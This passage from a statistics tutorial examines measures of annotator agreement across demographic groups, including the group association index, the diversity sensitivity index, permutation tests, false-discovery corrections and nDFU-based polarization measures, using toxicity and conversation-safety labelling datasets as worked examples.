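Like normalized cross-kappa, GAI is unstable when its denominator is small. If within-group agreement is 0.75, a fall in cross-kappa from 0.60 to 0.56 raises GAI from 1.25 to 1.34. If within-group agreement is 0.15, the same 0.04 fall, from 0.12 to 0.08, raises GAI from 1.25 to 1.88. Agreement on toxicity labels is usually closer to the second case. Republican women have the highest GAI for the YouTube comments, 1.43, with a within-group agreement of 0.170 and a cross-kappa of 0.118. With a cross-kappa of 0.150, about the same as for men and for women overall, their GAI would have been 1.13.

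The index is undefined when cross-kappa is zero and changes sign when cross-kappa falls below zero. In Wong and colleagues' facial-expression labels, annotators in Mexico City agreed with each other about contentment at 0.449, but their cross-kappa with Kuala Lumpur was −0.034. If these two cities were the whole pool, Mexico City's GAI would be −13, whereas a cross-kappa of 0.034 would have made it 13. Sorting groups by GAI would therefore put Mexico City at the bottom, below groups with no association, even though its annotators agree fairly well with each other and not at all with outsiders.

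The numerator is also unreliable when few members of a group labelled the same items. D3 has 41 annotators in its "other" gender category, and their GAI of 2.17 is the second highest in the dataset. They make 820 possible pairs, but two people can be compared only if they labelled the same batch. With about 130 batches, random assignment would leave only about six comparable pairs. Six pairs, even with 35 comments each, are weak evidence of how non-binary people see offensive language. Independent men have a GAI of 1.51 in the Twitter, Reddit and 4chan labels, but each comment had only five annotators, so it must have been fairly rare for two or more Independent men to label the same comment.

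Inverting the ratio avoids the problem of a small cross-kappa. Wong and colleagues suggested dividing cross-kappa by the experts' within-group agreement when comparing a crowd with experts, which gives the inverse of the experts' GAI. A cross-kappa near zero then gives a result near zero. Using only the experts' consistency also makes more sense in this setting, because a project that wants to replace experts with crowd workers cares about the crowd's carelessness as well as any difference in its view, and both lower the figure. There is less reason to leave out one group's consistency when comparing demographic groups, since neither is the standard for the other.

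Another option is to subtract cross-kappa from within-group agreement. The difference is 0.48 for contentment in Mexico City and 0.05 for Republican women, and it doesn't jump when cross-kappa passes zero. It still mixes a group's internal consistency with its difference from others, and a gap of 0.05 means more when agreement is 0.15 than when it is 0.80. It is probably most useful for checking whether a striking GAI comes from a sizeable gap or a tiny denominator.

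### The diversity sensitivity index

GAI describes one group, but a project that is recruiting annotators may want to know which attributes matter. Is it more important to balance the pool by age, by gender or by race? For this purpose, Prabhakaran and colleagues define the diversity sensitivity index (DSI) of an attribute as the largest GAI among its groups:

$$\text{DSI} = \max(\text{GAI}_1, \dots, \text{GAI}_K)$$

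where $K$ is the number of groups. They prefer the largest value to the average because an attribute can matter even if only one of its groups stands out. An average could indeed hide that group. But the largest of several uncertain numbers tends to be too high, and the problem gets worse with more groups or more uncertainty.

Suppose an attribute makes no difference at all, and each group's GAI varies around 1 only by chance, following a bell curve. If the groups' values are independent, the average DSI would be:

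| Number of groups | Standard deviation of GAI 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.03 | 1.06 | 1.11 |
| 5 | 1.06 | 1.12 | 1.23 |
| 10 | 1.08 | 1.15 | 1.31 |
| 30 | 1.10 | 1.20 | 1.41 |

Combining attributes creates more groups with fewer people in each, which moves an analysis both down the table and to the right. With a fixed pool of annotators, going from two large groups to 30 small ones could raise DSI from 1.03 to 1.41 even if the annotators' backgrounds had no influence on their labels. The exact figures will differ in real data, because GAIs for groups that share a pool aren't independent and their errors aren't normally distributed when cross-kappa is small, but DSI should still rise.

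In DICES-350, DSI is 1.07 for gender (two groups), 1.05 for age (three), 1.14 for race or ethnicity (five), and 1.26 for race and gender combined (ten). Prabhakaran and colleagues conclude that recruiters should give priority to race and gender, and that age may matter less. That may be correct, but chance alone would tend to produce much the same order. The 1.26 comes from the nine White men, and the lowest GAI comes from a group of the same size, the nine Asian women. The White men's value remained significant after a correction for multiple tests, which is some evidence that it is more than the highest of ten chance results.

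In DIVE, splitting groups widens the spread of GAIs but hardly changes their average. The five ethnic groups have GAIs from 0.98 to 1.12, with an average of 1.04. Splitting each into three age groups gives 15 groups, with GAIs from 0.83 to 1.38 and an average of 1.05. DSI therefore rises by 0.26, but the lowest GAI also falls by 0.15. Rastogi and colleagues cite the high values as evidence that combined groups are more cohesive than broad ones. But only eight of the 15 have a higher GAI than their ethnic group as a whole, and the seven with a lower GAI include all five of the oldest groups. The two highest GAIs, for Black annotators in the two younger age groups, remained significant after correction and are better evidence of a shared view than the general rise in DSI.

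Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos saw a similar effect when they tried to explain polarization, which occurs when an item's ratings cluster around separate points of the scale. For each conversation in the DICES datasets, they randomly divided the annotators into groups of at least three, and repeated this 1,000 times. Every conversation had at least one random group with no polarization inside it, so that group seemed to explain all the conversation's polarization. They attribute this to the low level of polarization in DICES, but searching so many small groups would probably find some unpolarized ones anyway. For their own measure, they replaced the best random group with the average over random groups of the same sizes as the real ones.

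A similar comparison would make DSI more useful. Prabhakaran and colleagues say that DSI is significant whenever the GAI it comes from is significant, but a GAI chosen because it is the largest needs a stricter test. If ten independent groups each have a 5% chance of a falsely significant GAI, the chance of at least one false result is about 40%. A fair test would compare the DSI of race and gender with the largest GAI among ten random groups of the same sizes, repeating the random draw many times.

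## Testing whether a group's agreement differs from chance

Nine annotators picked at random from a pool will seldom have the same alpha as the whole pool. Before interpreting a group's agreement or its GAI, we need to know how much those values vary among random groups of the same size.

Ordinary significance tests can't show whether a group's agreement differs from chance, because they assume independent observations. The 22 Latine annotators in DICES-350 form 231 pairs, and comparing every pair on all 350 conversations gives 80,850 comparisons. But each person belongs to 21 of the pairs, so one careless annotator lowers agreement in all 21, and one confusing conversation causes disagreements throughout the group. A test that treated the 80,850 comparisons as independent would find almost any difference significant. Prabhakaran and colleagues therefore use a permutation test, which preserves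 these dependencies.

### The procedure

The test needs the table of labels and the table of annotators' attributes.

1. Calculate the group's alpha, cross-kappa or GAI from the real data.
2. Leave every annotator's labels alone and shuffle the rows of the attribute table, so that each person gets somebody's complete profile at random.
3. Recalculate the measure for the people who now have the group's profile.
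4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times. Pandita and colleagues used 1,000 shuffles.
5. Find the share of shuffled values at least as extreme as the real one. This share is the p-value.

Each shuffle preserves how strict each annotator is and how hard each conversation is. Because profiles move as a whole, it also preserves the size of every group and every combination of attributes.

In version 1 of the 20-comment example, there are only six ways to choose the two members of group A:

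| Members of group A | Alpha | Cross-kappa | GAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 and A2 (the real group) | 1.00 | 0.40 | 2.50 |
| B1 and B2 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 2.50 |
| Any of the four mixed pairs | 0.42 | 0.70 | 0.59 |

Two of the six assignments give a GAI as high as the real one, so the p-value is 2/6, or 0.33. The groups are as clearly divided as possible on those six comments, but with four annotators the p-value can't be any lower.

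### What a rejection shows

Prabhakaran and colleagues' null hypothesis is that the value of the measure for a group is independent of its members' demographic profiles. Shuffling the profiles relies on a slightly stronger assumption, that any assignment of them to these annotators was equally likely, whatever labels the annotators gave. For two groups, this holds if their labels come from the same distribution, a condition that *Permutation Tests at Nonparametric Rates* (2021) calls the "sharp null hypothesis". The test's false-positive rate is then correct even in small samples.

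Rejecting the null hypothesis shows only that a group's agreement, either among its members (within-group agreement) or with outsiders (cross-kappa), is higher or lower than would be expected of a random group of the same size. As with GAI, the cause could be carelessness or strictness instead of a shared view. The test also doesn't show that the attribute that defines the group is responsible. If most of the older annotators came from one recruitment site, a significant result for age could be an effect of the site.

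Permutation tests can also reject for reasons unrelated to the quantity the analyst is testing. *Exact and asymptotically robust permutation tests* (Chung and Romano, 2013) shows this for averages. Suppose a group makes up a tenth of a large pool and has the same average strictness as everyone else, but the standard deviation of its members' strictness is twice as large. By the paper's formulas, a test of the difference in average strictness at the 0.05 level would reject about 25% of the time. If the group's standard deviation were half as large as everyone else's, the test would reject about 0.1% of the time. In large samples, the problem disappears if the groups are the same size or if the analyst divides the difference by its standard error in every shuffle. Dividing by the standard error should in principle work for GAI too, though it means calculating a standard error thousands of times.

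A GAI should be compared with its own shuffled values rather than with 1. For the YouTube comments, Pandita and colleagues report median shuffled GAIs from 0.961 for Democratic men to 0.994 for Independent women. In D3, Prabhakaran and colleagues mark the GAI of 0.932 for annotators aged 18 to 30 from Oceania as higher than expected under the null hypothesis, although a value below 1 seems to indicate weak cohesion.

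### The published p-value

The definition that Prabhakaran and colleagues give differs from the share in step 5. If $s$ is the real value and $s^*$ stands for the $N$ shuffled values, it is

$$p = \begin{cases} \#\{s^* < s\}/N & \text{if } s \text{ is below the median of the } s^* \\ \#\{s^* > s\}/N & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The analyst checks which side of the median of the shuffled values the real value falls on, then calculates the p-value as the fraction of shuffled values that are farther out on that side. This p-value can't exceed about 0.5. If the null hypothesis is true, the real value has a 5% chance of landing in the lowest 5% of the shuffled values and a 5% chance of landing in the highest 5%. Both count as significant at the 0.05 level, so the test rejects about 10% of true null hypotheses.

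The formula also ignores ties. In version 1 of the example no shuffle gives a GAI *above* 2.5, so the published p-value would be 0, from four annotators. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, explain why this can't be right. The real assignment is one of the possible ones, so at least one assignment is always as extreme as the real one. They recommend adding 1 to both counts, and *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) proves that this gives exact p-values when every shuffle is a different assignment. Allowing for both tails as well, we get

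$$p = \min\left(1,\ 2 \times \frac{b+1}{m+1}\right)$$

where $m$ is the number of shuffles and $b$ is the number at least as extreme as the real value, on its side of the median. Suppose 30 of 1,000 shuffles exceed the real value and none equal it. The published p-value is 0.030, and the corrected one is $2 \times 31/1{,}001 = 0.062$. An analyst who decided in advance to look only for unusually high values can leave out the doubling.

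For DICES-350, Prabhakaran and colleagues mark 17 of the 60 values of alpha, cross-kappa and GAI as significant before correcting for the number of tests. If they applied the formula as written, chance alone would produce about six significant values rather than three. Their claim that they found many more significant results than chance would predict still seems right, although the 60 tests overlap heavily. Individual results that only just reached 0.05 are much less secure.

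### Correcting for many tests

With 20 groups and several measures, some results will look significant by chance. One response is to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the results declared significant. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure does this by sorting the $M$ p-values from smallest to largest and finding the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th p-value is at most $0.05 \times k/M$. The analyst then declares the results with the $k$ smallest p-values significant.

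Suppose ten groups have p-values of 0.001, 0.008, 0.012, 0.030 and 0.041, with the other five above 0.10. Without correction, five are significant at the 0.05 level. The Benjamini–Hochberg limits for the five smallest p-values are 0.005, 0.010, 0.015, 0.020 and 0.025, so only the first three remain significant. The stricter Bonferroni correction compares every p-value with $0.05/10 = 0.005$, which leaves only one significant.

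If those p-values came from the published formula, we would have to double them first, and then only one would be significant under the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure too. Using one-tail p-values without doubling them controls the false discovery rate at 10% instead of 5%. The procedure's guarantee on that rate also requires the tests to be independent or positively related, which may not be true for groups drawn from one pool.

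Prabhakaran and colleagues report significance both before and after correcting for multiple comparisons, with one asterisk for results below 0.05 before correction and two for those that survive it. They report both because researchers disagree about how to correct in exploratory work, where a strict correction can hide real discoveries. Pandita and colleagues don't correct their p-values and use them as a relative measure of which results stand out. Reporting two levels is a reasonable compromise as long as readers don't treat one asterisk as a finding, but printing the p-values would be better.

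Avoiding zeros matters more when corrections are applied, because a p-value of 0 remains significant after any correction. Phipson and Smyth describe testing 30,000 genes with 1,000 shuffles each, which would produce about 30 zeros even if no gene had any effect. The DICES-350 analysis tests 20 groups on seven measures, and with 1,000 shuffles the published formula would give an average of 0.28 false zeros across those 140 tests. Adding 1 to the counts prevents zeros, but 1,000 shuffles are then too few for one result among the 140 to remain significant on its own. That requires a p-value of 0.00036, which takes at least 5,600 shuffles.

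No correction for multiple comparisons accounts for those that an analyst tried and left out. Prabhakaran and colleagues say they chose not to explore more combinations of attributes, to reduce the risk of searching until something looked significant. They also skipped combinations of race and age in DICES-350 because some of those groups were too small to test. Both are good reasons, but choosing the combinations before seeing any labels would be a stronger safeguard against selective searching.

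### Batches and overlapping attributes

Shuffling all rows freely is valid only if any annotator could have had any profile. If every batch in D3 has exactly the required three annotators from each of the eight regions, each region has three pairs of annotators per batch. After a free shuffle, a region averages 4.3 pairs per batch, with none in some batches and many in others. The shuffled data no longer have the design of the real data, so their alphas may vary by more or less than they should. The published procedure does not account for this. A safer test of region shuffles profiles only among annotators who worked on the same batch.

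*Permutation inference for the general linear model* (Winkler, Ridgway and colleagues, 2014), a brain imaging paper, describes this kind of restriction. Depending on the design, the analyst shuffles within blocks or shuffles whole blocks. Whole blocks are the right unit when people who work together share an attribute. Suppose a company has four offices with ten annotators each, two offices in one country and two in another, and colleagues discuss difficult comments. The analyst should then shuffle offices rather than people. There are only six possible assignments, so the smallest possible p-value is no lower with these 40 annotators than with the four in version 1.

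The shuffle needs a similar restriction when attributes are correlated. In D3, 60% of annotators from Sub-Saharan Africa are between 18 and 30, compared with 31% of those from Oceania. With an unrestricted shuffle, some differences between regions would therefore look like differences between ages. Shuffling ages only among people from the same region avoids this.

The choice of shuffle also changes the meaning of a result for a combined group. Western Europeans aged 18 to 30 have an alpha of 0.177, compared with 0.135 for all Western Europeans and about 0.11 for both men and women in the whole pool. Shuffling complete profiles compares 0.177 with the alphas of random groups from the whole pool, but Western Europeans as a whole already agree more than such groups typically do. To test whether age makes a further difference, we have to compare 0.177 with the alphas of random groups of Western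 Europeans.

Rastogi and colleagues apply the same principle to the harm ratings in DIVE. They compare men's ratings with women's separately within each combination of age group, ethnicity and topic, then average the results, weighted by each combination's share of the data. If age is recorded in years, an annotator may have nobody of the same age to swap with. Winkler and colleagues favour methods that first remove the estimated effect of age and then shuffle what remains, but these need a linear model of the ratings and are hard to apply to alpha.

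*Multi-level block permutation* finds that restricted shuffling controls false positives even when observations depend strongly on one another, but unavoidably loses power because fewer assignments are possible. For example, if we shuffle ages within both region and batch in D3, many cells have only three people, and a cell where all three are the same age contributes nothing to the test.

### An interval for GAI

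A p-value of 0.01 could come from a GAI of 1.05 in a large group or 1.50 in a small one. The range of the shuffled values doesn't show how uncertain this group's GAI is, because it describes random groups. *Permutation Tests at Nonparametric Rates* points out that the distribution of shuffled values generally differs from the sampling distribution of the estimate.

That paper builds intervals from permutation tests by transforming one group's data and finding which transformations the test doesn't reject. This works well for a difference in averages, where the analyst can add a constant to every score in that group. But there is no obvious way to alter a set of yes-or-no labels so that GAI equals a chosen value, such as 1.2.

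A jackknife is more practical. For a full table like DICES-350, leave out one annotator at a time, recalculate the logarithm of GAI, and calculate

$$V_{\text{annotators}} = \frac{n_G-1}{n_G}\sum_{i \in G}(\theta_{-i}-\bar\theta_G)^2 + \frac{n_R-1}{n_R}\sum_{j \in R}(\theta_{-j}-\bar\theta_R)^2$$

Here $G$ is the group, $R$ is everyone else, $n_G$ and $n_R$ are their sizes, $\theta_{-i}$ is the log of GAI without annotator $i$, and $\bar\theta_G$ and $\bar\theta_R$ are the averages of these values over each set of people. Then do the same for items, leaving out one conversation at a time, and add the two variances. Suppose GAI is 1.20, and the standard errors of its logarithm are 0.10 from annotators and 0.07 from items. The combined standard error is 0.122, and the 95% interval is

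$$\exp(0.182 \pm 1.96 \times 0.122) = 0.94 \text{ to } 1.52$$

The logarithm keeps the interval positive and suits a ratio, but the method fails if alpha or cross-kappa is close to zero. For D3, the analyst can leave out whole batches instead. This approach adapts standard methods to GAI, so it is worth testing first on simulated labels with the same design.

### How large the groups need to be

When two groups make up the whole pool, their sizes limit the p-value directly. Cross-kappa stays the same if the groups swap places, so every assignment has a twin with the same value. The smallest possible p-value for unusually *low* agreement between the groups is therefore 2 divided by the number of assignments:

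| Annotators in each group | Possible assignments | Smallest p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 20 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 70 | 0.029 |
| 5 | 252 | 0.008 |

With groups this small, it is easy to go through every assignment instead of shuffling at random.

A larger pool provides enough possible assignments for the test, since there are about 4.6 million ways to choose four annotators out of 104. But small random groups vary so much that even a large departure from chance may not be significant. In DICES-350, the four multiracial women have a GAI of 0.312, which is not significant, while the nine Asian women have a less extreme GAI of 0.540, which is significant before correction.

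The standard deviation of alpha across random groups is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of group size. If it is 0.03 for groups of nine, the group's true alpha must differ from the pool's by about 2.8 standard deviations, or 0.084, for the test to have an 80% chance of giving a two-sided p-value below 0.05. That difference is half the typical alpha in DICES-350. With 36 annotators, a difference of 0.042 would be enough. If the result must remain significant after correcting for 20 tests, the group needs to be about 1.9 times as large for the same difference to be detectable.

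Even a group with many people can provide too little data to measure agreement when each person labels only a few items. Rastogi and colleagues recruited 23 to 25 people for each of 30 combinations of gender, age and ethnicity, but each person rated only about 50 of the 1,000 images. On average, a combination has 1,066 ratings spread over 936 images, so only about 130 of its ratings are of an image that another member had already rated, which is very little data for measuring agreement within the combination. The design works better for broader groups, such as Black women of all ages.

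Pandita and colleagues call the number of annotators needed from each group an open question, and no single number will suit every project. A project can at least plan for the following:

- List the groups and combinations to test before collecting labels, and count the tests.
- Check that the smallest possible p-value, under the shuffle that the design allows, is below the limit after correction.
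- Put at least two members of each group in every batch, and preferably more, since a lone member adds nothing to within-group agreement.
- Recruit similar numbers for each combination of attributes, so that age doesn't stand in for region.
- Recruit extra people to replace those whose labels fail quality checks.
- Simulate the study using a full table such as DICES-350. Draw groups of the planned size, change some of their labels to create a difference worth detecting, and count how often the test finds it.

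## Measures based on the spread of ratings: entropy, majority size and polarization

Alpha, cross-kappa and GAI all count disagreements between pairs of annotators. Other measures capture the size of the majority on each item, or whether the item's ratings split into two opposing groups. Prabhakaran and colleagues calculated several of these measures for DICES-350, and agreement looks much higher on them than on alpha. Alpha is 0.187 for men and 0.160 for women, yet in both groups an average of about 70% of annotators chose a conversation's most common label.

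### Majority size and negentropy

Plurality size is the share of a group that chooses an item's most common label, averaged over items. Negentropy measures how far the labels are from an even spread. If $p_{ik}$ is the share of the group that gives item $i$ the label $k$, and there are $n$ items and $K$ possible labels, then

$$\text{plurality size} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_k p_{ik}, \qquad \text{negentropy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\ln K + \sum_{k} p_{ik}\ln p_{ik}\right)$$

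The sum over $k$ is the negative of entropy. Entropy is largest, at $\ln K$, when every label is equally common, so negentropy is 0 for an even spread and $\ln K$ when everyone agrees. For yes-or-no labels, the maximum is $\ln 2$, or about 0.69.

| 20-comment example | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality size, all four annotators | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Plurality size, each group | 1.00 | 0.90 |
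| Negentropy, all four annotators | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Negentropy, each group | 0.69 | 0.55 |

Like alpha, both measures give the same pooled value for the two versions and a higher within-group value for version 1. But the groups in version 2 also score higher than the pool, even though their members are no more like-minded than random pairs. A small group tends to have a large majority just because it is small, and a group of one is always unanimous. If everyone chose between two ratings by tossing a coin, the average plurality size would be 0.69 in a group of four and 0.54 in a group of 104.

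When everyone labels every item and a group is split into subgroups, the subgroups' average negentropy and plurality size, weighted by subgroup size, are never lower than the whole group's. In DICES-350, for example, the four multiracial women have an alpha of only 0.041, but their negentropy is 0.470, compared with 0.362 for all women. The raw values of large and small groups therefore can't be compared. The permutation tests are still valid because they compare each group with random groups of the same size. A random group of four would typically have a negentropy above 0.470.

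The printed values for D3 need checking before use. Prabhakaran and colleagues list plurality sizes between 0.152 and 0.424, but the more common of two labels must have a share of at least 0.5. The negentropies in the same tables rise with group size, from 0.030 for the 41 annotators of "other" gender to 0.634 for women, when they should fall. That column may contain entropy instead.

### Cross-negentropy and voting agreement

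Two further measures compare groups. Cross-negentropy replaces entropy with cross-entropy, which combines one group's shares $p_{ik}$ with the other group's shares $q_{ik}$. Prabhakaran and colleagues don't print a formula, but the obvious one is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\ln K + \sum_k p_{ik}\ln q_{ik}\right)$$

This measure changes if the groups swap places, and it is minus infinity if one group uses a label that nobody in the other group chose, as happens with comment 15 in both versions of the example. It therefore needs some adjustment, and the published values appear to include one. By the formula, a group's cross-negentropy can't exceed its own negentropy, but women in DICES-350 have a cross-negentropy of 0.404 and a negentropy of 0.362. Dropping the labels that one group never used could explain this. An analyst who doesn't know the adjustment can't reproduce the measure,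 so cross-kappa is a safer choice.

Voting agreement, which the results tables call "plurality agreement", is easier to interpret. For each item, the analyst finds each group's most common label, as if the group had voted, then calculates alpha between the two columns of results. In version 1 of the example, the groups' votes differ on six of the 20 comments and voting agreement is 0.42. In version 2, each group has a tied vote on comments 17 to 20. Leaving out those comments gives 0.76, counting ties as "toxic" gives 0.80, and settling them by coin toss gives about 0.6 on average. Ties are rarer in large groups, but D3 has combined groups with only one or two members on many comments.

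A majority vote also doesn't show how large the majority is. If 51% of men and 49% of women call a comment toxic, the two groups' majority votes differ even though their ratings are almost identical. If 51% of men and 100% of women call it toxic, their majority votes agree despite the large gap in ratings.

### Why these values can be high when alpha is near 0.2

Prabhakaran and colleagues suggest that alpha may overcompensate for class imbalance, since DICES-350 has about two "safe" labels for every "unsafe" one. This imbalance is too mild to matter much. Ignoring the "unsure" labels, chance disagreement is 0.44, compared with 0.50 for a balanced set, and using 0.50 would raise an alpha of 0.17 only to 0.26. They also point to the many pairs of raters in large groups and the 350 conversations on which each pair can differ, but alpha averages over both.

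The simpler explanation is that plurality size isn't corrected for chance agreement. If annotators labelled conversations without reading them and said "safe" two times out of three, alpha would be zero, but plurality size in a large group would be about 0.67. The actual values are 0.707 for men and 0.685 for women, so nearly all of the apparent agreement could come from "safe" being the more common answer.

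Plurality size and alpha can rank groups in opposite orders. White annotators have the largest plurality size of the five racial and ethnic groups in DICES-350, 0.744, and share the lowest alpha, 0.145. Much of the difference probably comes from the White men, who chose "safe" nearly three times as often as "unsafe". Nine people labelling at random in that proportion would have a plurality size of about 0.76, while these nine men had 0.835. Their plurality size shows that they usually gave the same answer, which matters if a project plans to take a vote among them, but it isn't good evidence that they recognise the same conversations as unsafe.

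Negentropy also rises if annotators leave an option unused. With the three labels in DICES-350, the maximum is $\ln 3$, or 1.10. If half of a group says "safe", half says "unsafe" and nobody says "unsure", negentropy is still 0.41. Men's ratings have an average negentropy of 0.419, about what it would be if men split evenly between "safe" and "unsafe" on every conversation.

Voting agreement does correct for chance, but it is still high because a vote among dozens of people is much more reliable than one person's label. It is 0.800 between men and women in DICES-350, where cross-kappa is only 0.175. By the Spearman–Brown formula, the average labels of the 47 men and the 57 women each have a reliability of about 0.92, so the two votes will usually agree if the groups see the conversations alike. Cross-kappa is the relevant measure when one person will label each conversation, and voting agreement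 is relevant when a large panel will decide.

Voting agreement tends to be low for small groups, whatever their members think, because their votes are noisy. It is 0.438 for the four multiracial women, which is not significantly different from the scores of random groups of four.

### Polarization

Majority size and entropy ignore the order of a scale. A comment that half the annotators rate 1 and half rate 2 has the same majority size and entropy as one split evenly between 1 and 5. Only the second comment looks polarized, because its ratings are far apart on the scale.

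In 2019, Akhtar, Basile and Patti published an early index for measuring polarization in hate speech labels. According to Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos, it uses a chi-squared statistic, which measures how far counts depart from expectation, to compare variation inside groups with variation outside them. They object that the index still needs a conventional agreement measure alongside it.

A more recent measure works from the shape of the distribution alone and doesn't need any groups. Pavlopoulos and Likas (2024), in *Polarized Opinion Detection Improves the Detection of Toxic Language*, proposed the normalized distance from unimodality (nDFU). A distribution with a single peak is unimodal, and nDFU measures how far the ratings depart from that shape:

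$$\text{nDFU} = \frac{1}{f_m}\max_{i \neq m}\begin{cases} f_i - f_{i-1} & \text{if } i > m \\ f_i - f_{i+1} & \text{if } i < m \end{cases}$$

Here $f_i$ is the share of ratings at point $i$, and $m$ is the point with the largest share. The calculation starts at the highest bar of the histogram and moves outwards in each direction. nDFU is the largest step up divided by the height of the highest bar. If there is only one peak, every step goes down or stays level, and nDFU is 0.

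Suppose the shares of ratings 1 to 5 are 0.5, 0.1, 0, 0.1 and 0.3. The largest share is 0.5, at rating 1. From each rating to the next, the share changes by −0.4, −0.1, +0.1 and +0.2. The largest rise is 0.2, so nDFU is $0.2/0.5 = 0.4$.

| Shares at 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | Plurality size | Negentropy | Variance | nDFU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0, 0 | 0.5 | 0.92 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.5, 0, 0.5, 0, 0 | 0.5 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
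| 0.5, 0, 0, 0, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.92 | 4.00 | 1.0 |
| 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.00 | 2.00 | 0 |
| 0.5, 0.1, 0, 0.1, 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.44 | 3.24 | 0.4 |
| 0.5, 0.1, 0, 0, 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 3.61 | 0.8 |

Only nDFU distinguishes two camps from an even scatter. Variance, the average squared distance from the mean, is higher for the even scatter than for a split between 1 and 3. But nDFU ignores the distance between camps, so a split between 1 and 3 gets the same score as one between 1 and 5. It also depends heavily on where each peak's ratings fall. In the last two rows, moving a tenth of the ratings from 4 to 5 doubles nDFU, although opinion is divided in nearly the same way in both.

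On yes-or-no labels, nDFU is always 0, because a histogram with two bars can't rise as you move away from its peak. It therefore can't be used on the 20-comment example, or on D3 once the ratings are reduced to offensive and not offensive. With three labels, "no", "unsure" and "yes", the result depends on the order of the bars. Shares of 0.6 for "no", 0.1 for "unsure" and 0.3 for "yes" give an nDFU of 0.33 if "unsure" is in the middle and 0 if it is last.

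nDFU is very noisy when a comment has few ratings. If five annotators rate a comment 1, 1, 2, 3 and 4, nDFU is 0, but it rises to 0.5 if the last person chooses 5 instead. Established tests of unimodality also depend on the number of observations. *Z-Dip* (2025) criticizes Hartigan and Hartigan's dip test because it needs calibrating to the sample size and, in very large samples, rejects unimodality for trivial departures. Average nDFU shouldn't be compared between a dataset with five annotators per comment and one with 100.

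Pavlopoulos and Likas found a practical use for nDFU that avoids some of these problems. They put polarized comments in a separate class when training a classifier, which kept those comments from harming its performance on three abusive-language datasets. This shows that nDFU identifies comments worth treating differently, but not that demographic groups disagreed with each other about them.

### Attributing polarization to groups

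Pavlopoulos and Likas's original rule attributes polarization one item at a time. If an item's ratings are polarized overall but every group's ratings have an nDFU of exactly zero, the rule attributes the polarization to the grouping. For example, if all women rate a comment 5 and all men rate it 1, the rule attributes the split to gender.

The requirement of exactly zero is very strict. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos simulated a comment with an nDFU of 0.62 overall, 0.10 among women and 0.37 among men. Gender accounts for some of the division, but under the rule, none of it would be attributed to gender.

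Their main objection is that some polarization survives every possible split. For each comment, they looked for the least polarized group of at least three annotators:

$$\text{inherent polarization} = \min_{|S| \ge 3} \text{nDFU}(S)$$

where $S$ is any set of the comment's annotators. If this minimum is above zero, no division into groups of three or more can satisfy the original rule. They found many such comments in two datasets with about five annotators per comment, a toxicity dataset by Kumar and colleagues and a hate speech dataset by Sap and colleagues. They found none in DICES.

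They define inherent polarization as polarization that no known or latent grouping can explain, but this description is too strong. Suppose two women rate a comment 1, two men rate it 5, and a fifth person rates it 3. Every set of three or more ratings has an nDFU of at least 0.5, so the comment counts as inherently polarized, even though gender explains the 1s and 5s. The minimum misses this explanation only because it excludes groups of two.

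The result for DICES was also inevitable. Its questions have three possible answers, so among any five annotators, either at least three give the same answer or all three answers occur. Three annotators who give the same answer have an nDFU of 0, and so do three who each give a different answer, because their distribution is flat. Some trio therefore always has an nDFU of 0, even if the conversations are very divisive. The results are better evidence that five annotators per comment are too few for this kind of analysis than that some polarization has no explanation.

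Opposite effects cancel if the analyst pools the ratings of many comments to get round the shortage. In version 1 of the example, only group A finds comments 15 to 17 toxic, and only group B finds comments 18 to 20 toxic. Over all 20 comments, each group gives 20 toxic labels and 20 others, so the pooled ratings don't show the division between the groups. The same thing happens on a 5-point scale if one comment offends men and another offends women. Each gender's pooled ratings then have two peaks, as if its members had disagreed among themselves. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos rightly conclude that the analyst has to calculate nDFU for each comment and then average the results.

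### Apunim

Apunim, their replacement for the original rule, compares a group's internal polarization with that of random groups. For a group $\theta$, it works as follows.

1. Keep only the items whose ratings are polarized.
2. Calculate nDFU for the group's ratings of each item, and average over items. This is the observed polarization, $P_{\text{obs}}(\theta)$.
3. Divide each item's annotators at random into groups of the same sizes as the real ones, calculate nDFU, and repeat. The average over repetitions and items is the expected polarization, $P_{\text{apr}}$.
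4. Calculate

$$\text{apunim}(\theta) = \frac{P_{\text{obs}}(\theta) - P_{\text{apr}}}{1 - P_{\text{apr}}}$$

Using the average random group instead of the best one removes the problem with inherent polarization, and matching the group sizes accounts for the noise in small samples. Attribution also becomes a matter of degree, because a group can be somewhat less polarized than expected without reaching zero.

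The sign of apunim is confusing, however. By the formula, a positive value means that the group is *more* divided internally than a random group of the same size. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos instead take positive values to mean that the group's members fundamentally disagree with other annotators, and negative values to mean that the members disagree among themselves. The *Module Documentation* for their Python library, apunim, likewise describes a positive value as "increased polarization due to group differences".

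The library's own example gives the opposite sign. In Apunim's *Usage Examples*, group A rates one comment 1, 1 and 2 and another 2, 2 and 3, while group B rates the first 5, 5 and 4 and the second 4, 5 and 5. Annotators largely agree within each group and disagree between groups, which positive values are supposed to indicate, but the printed results are −1.35 for group A and −1.78 for group B.

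A calculation by hand also gives a negative value. Both groups have one peak on each comment, so $P_{\text{obs}}$ is 0. The average nDFU over all 20 possible trios is 0.75 for the first comment and 0.55 for the second, so $P_{\text{apr}}$ is 0.65 and apunim is $-0.65/0.35 = -1.86$ for both groups. The gap between the two printed values must come from the random draws, because the groups are the same size and both have a $P_{\text{obs}}$ of 0. When $P_{\text{apr}}$ is high, the denominator $1 - P_{\text{apr}}$ is small, which magnifies any error in $P_{\text{apr}}$.

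So unless an author has reversed the formula, a negative apunim is evidence of a shared view, and a positive one suggests internal division. The published explanations are reversed, so it is worth running a small example with a known answer before interpreting any results. PyPI's page for the *Apunim* library lists release 1.0.6, which is later than the one used in the paper's experiments, so analysts should also record which release they used.

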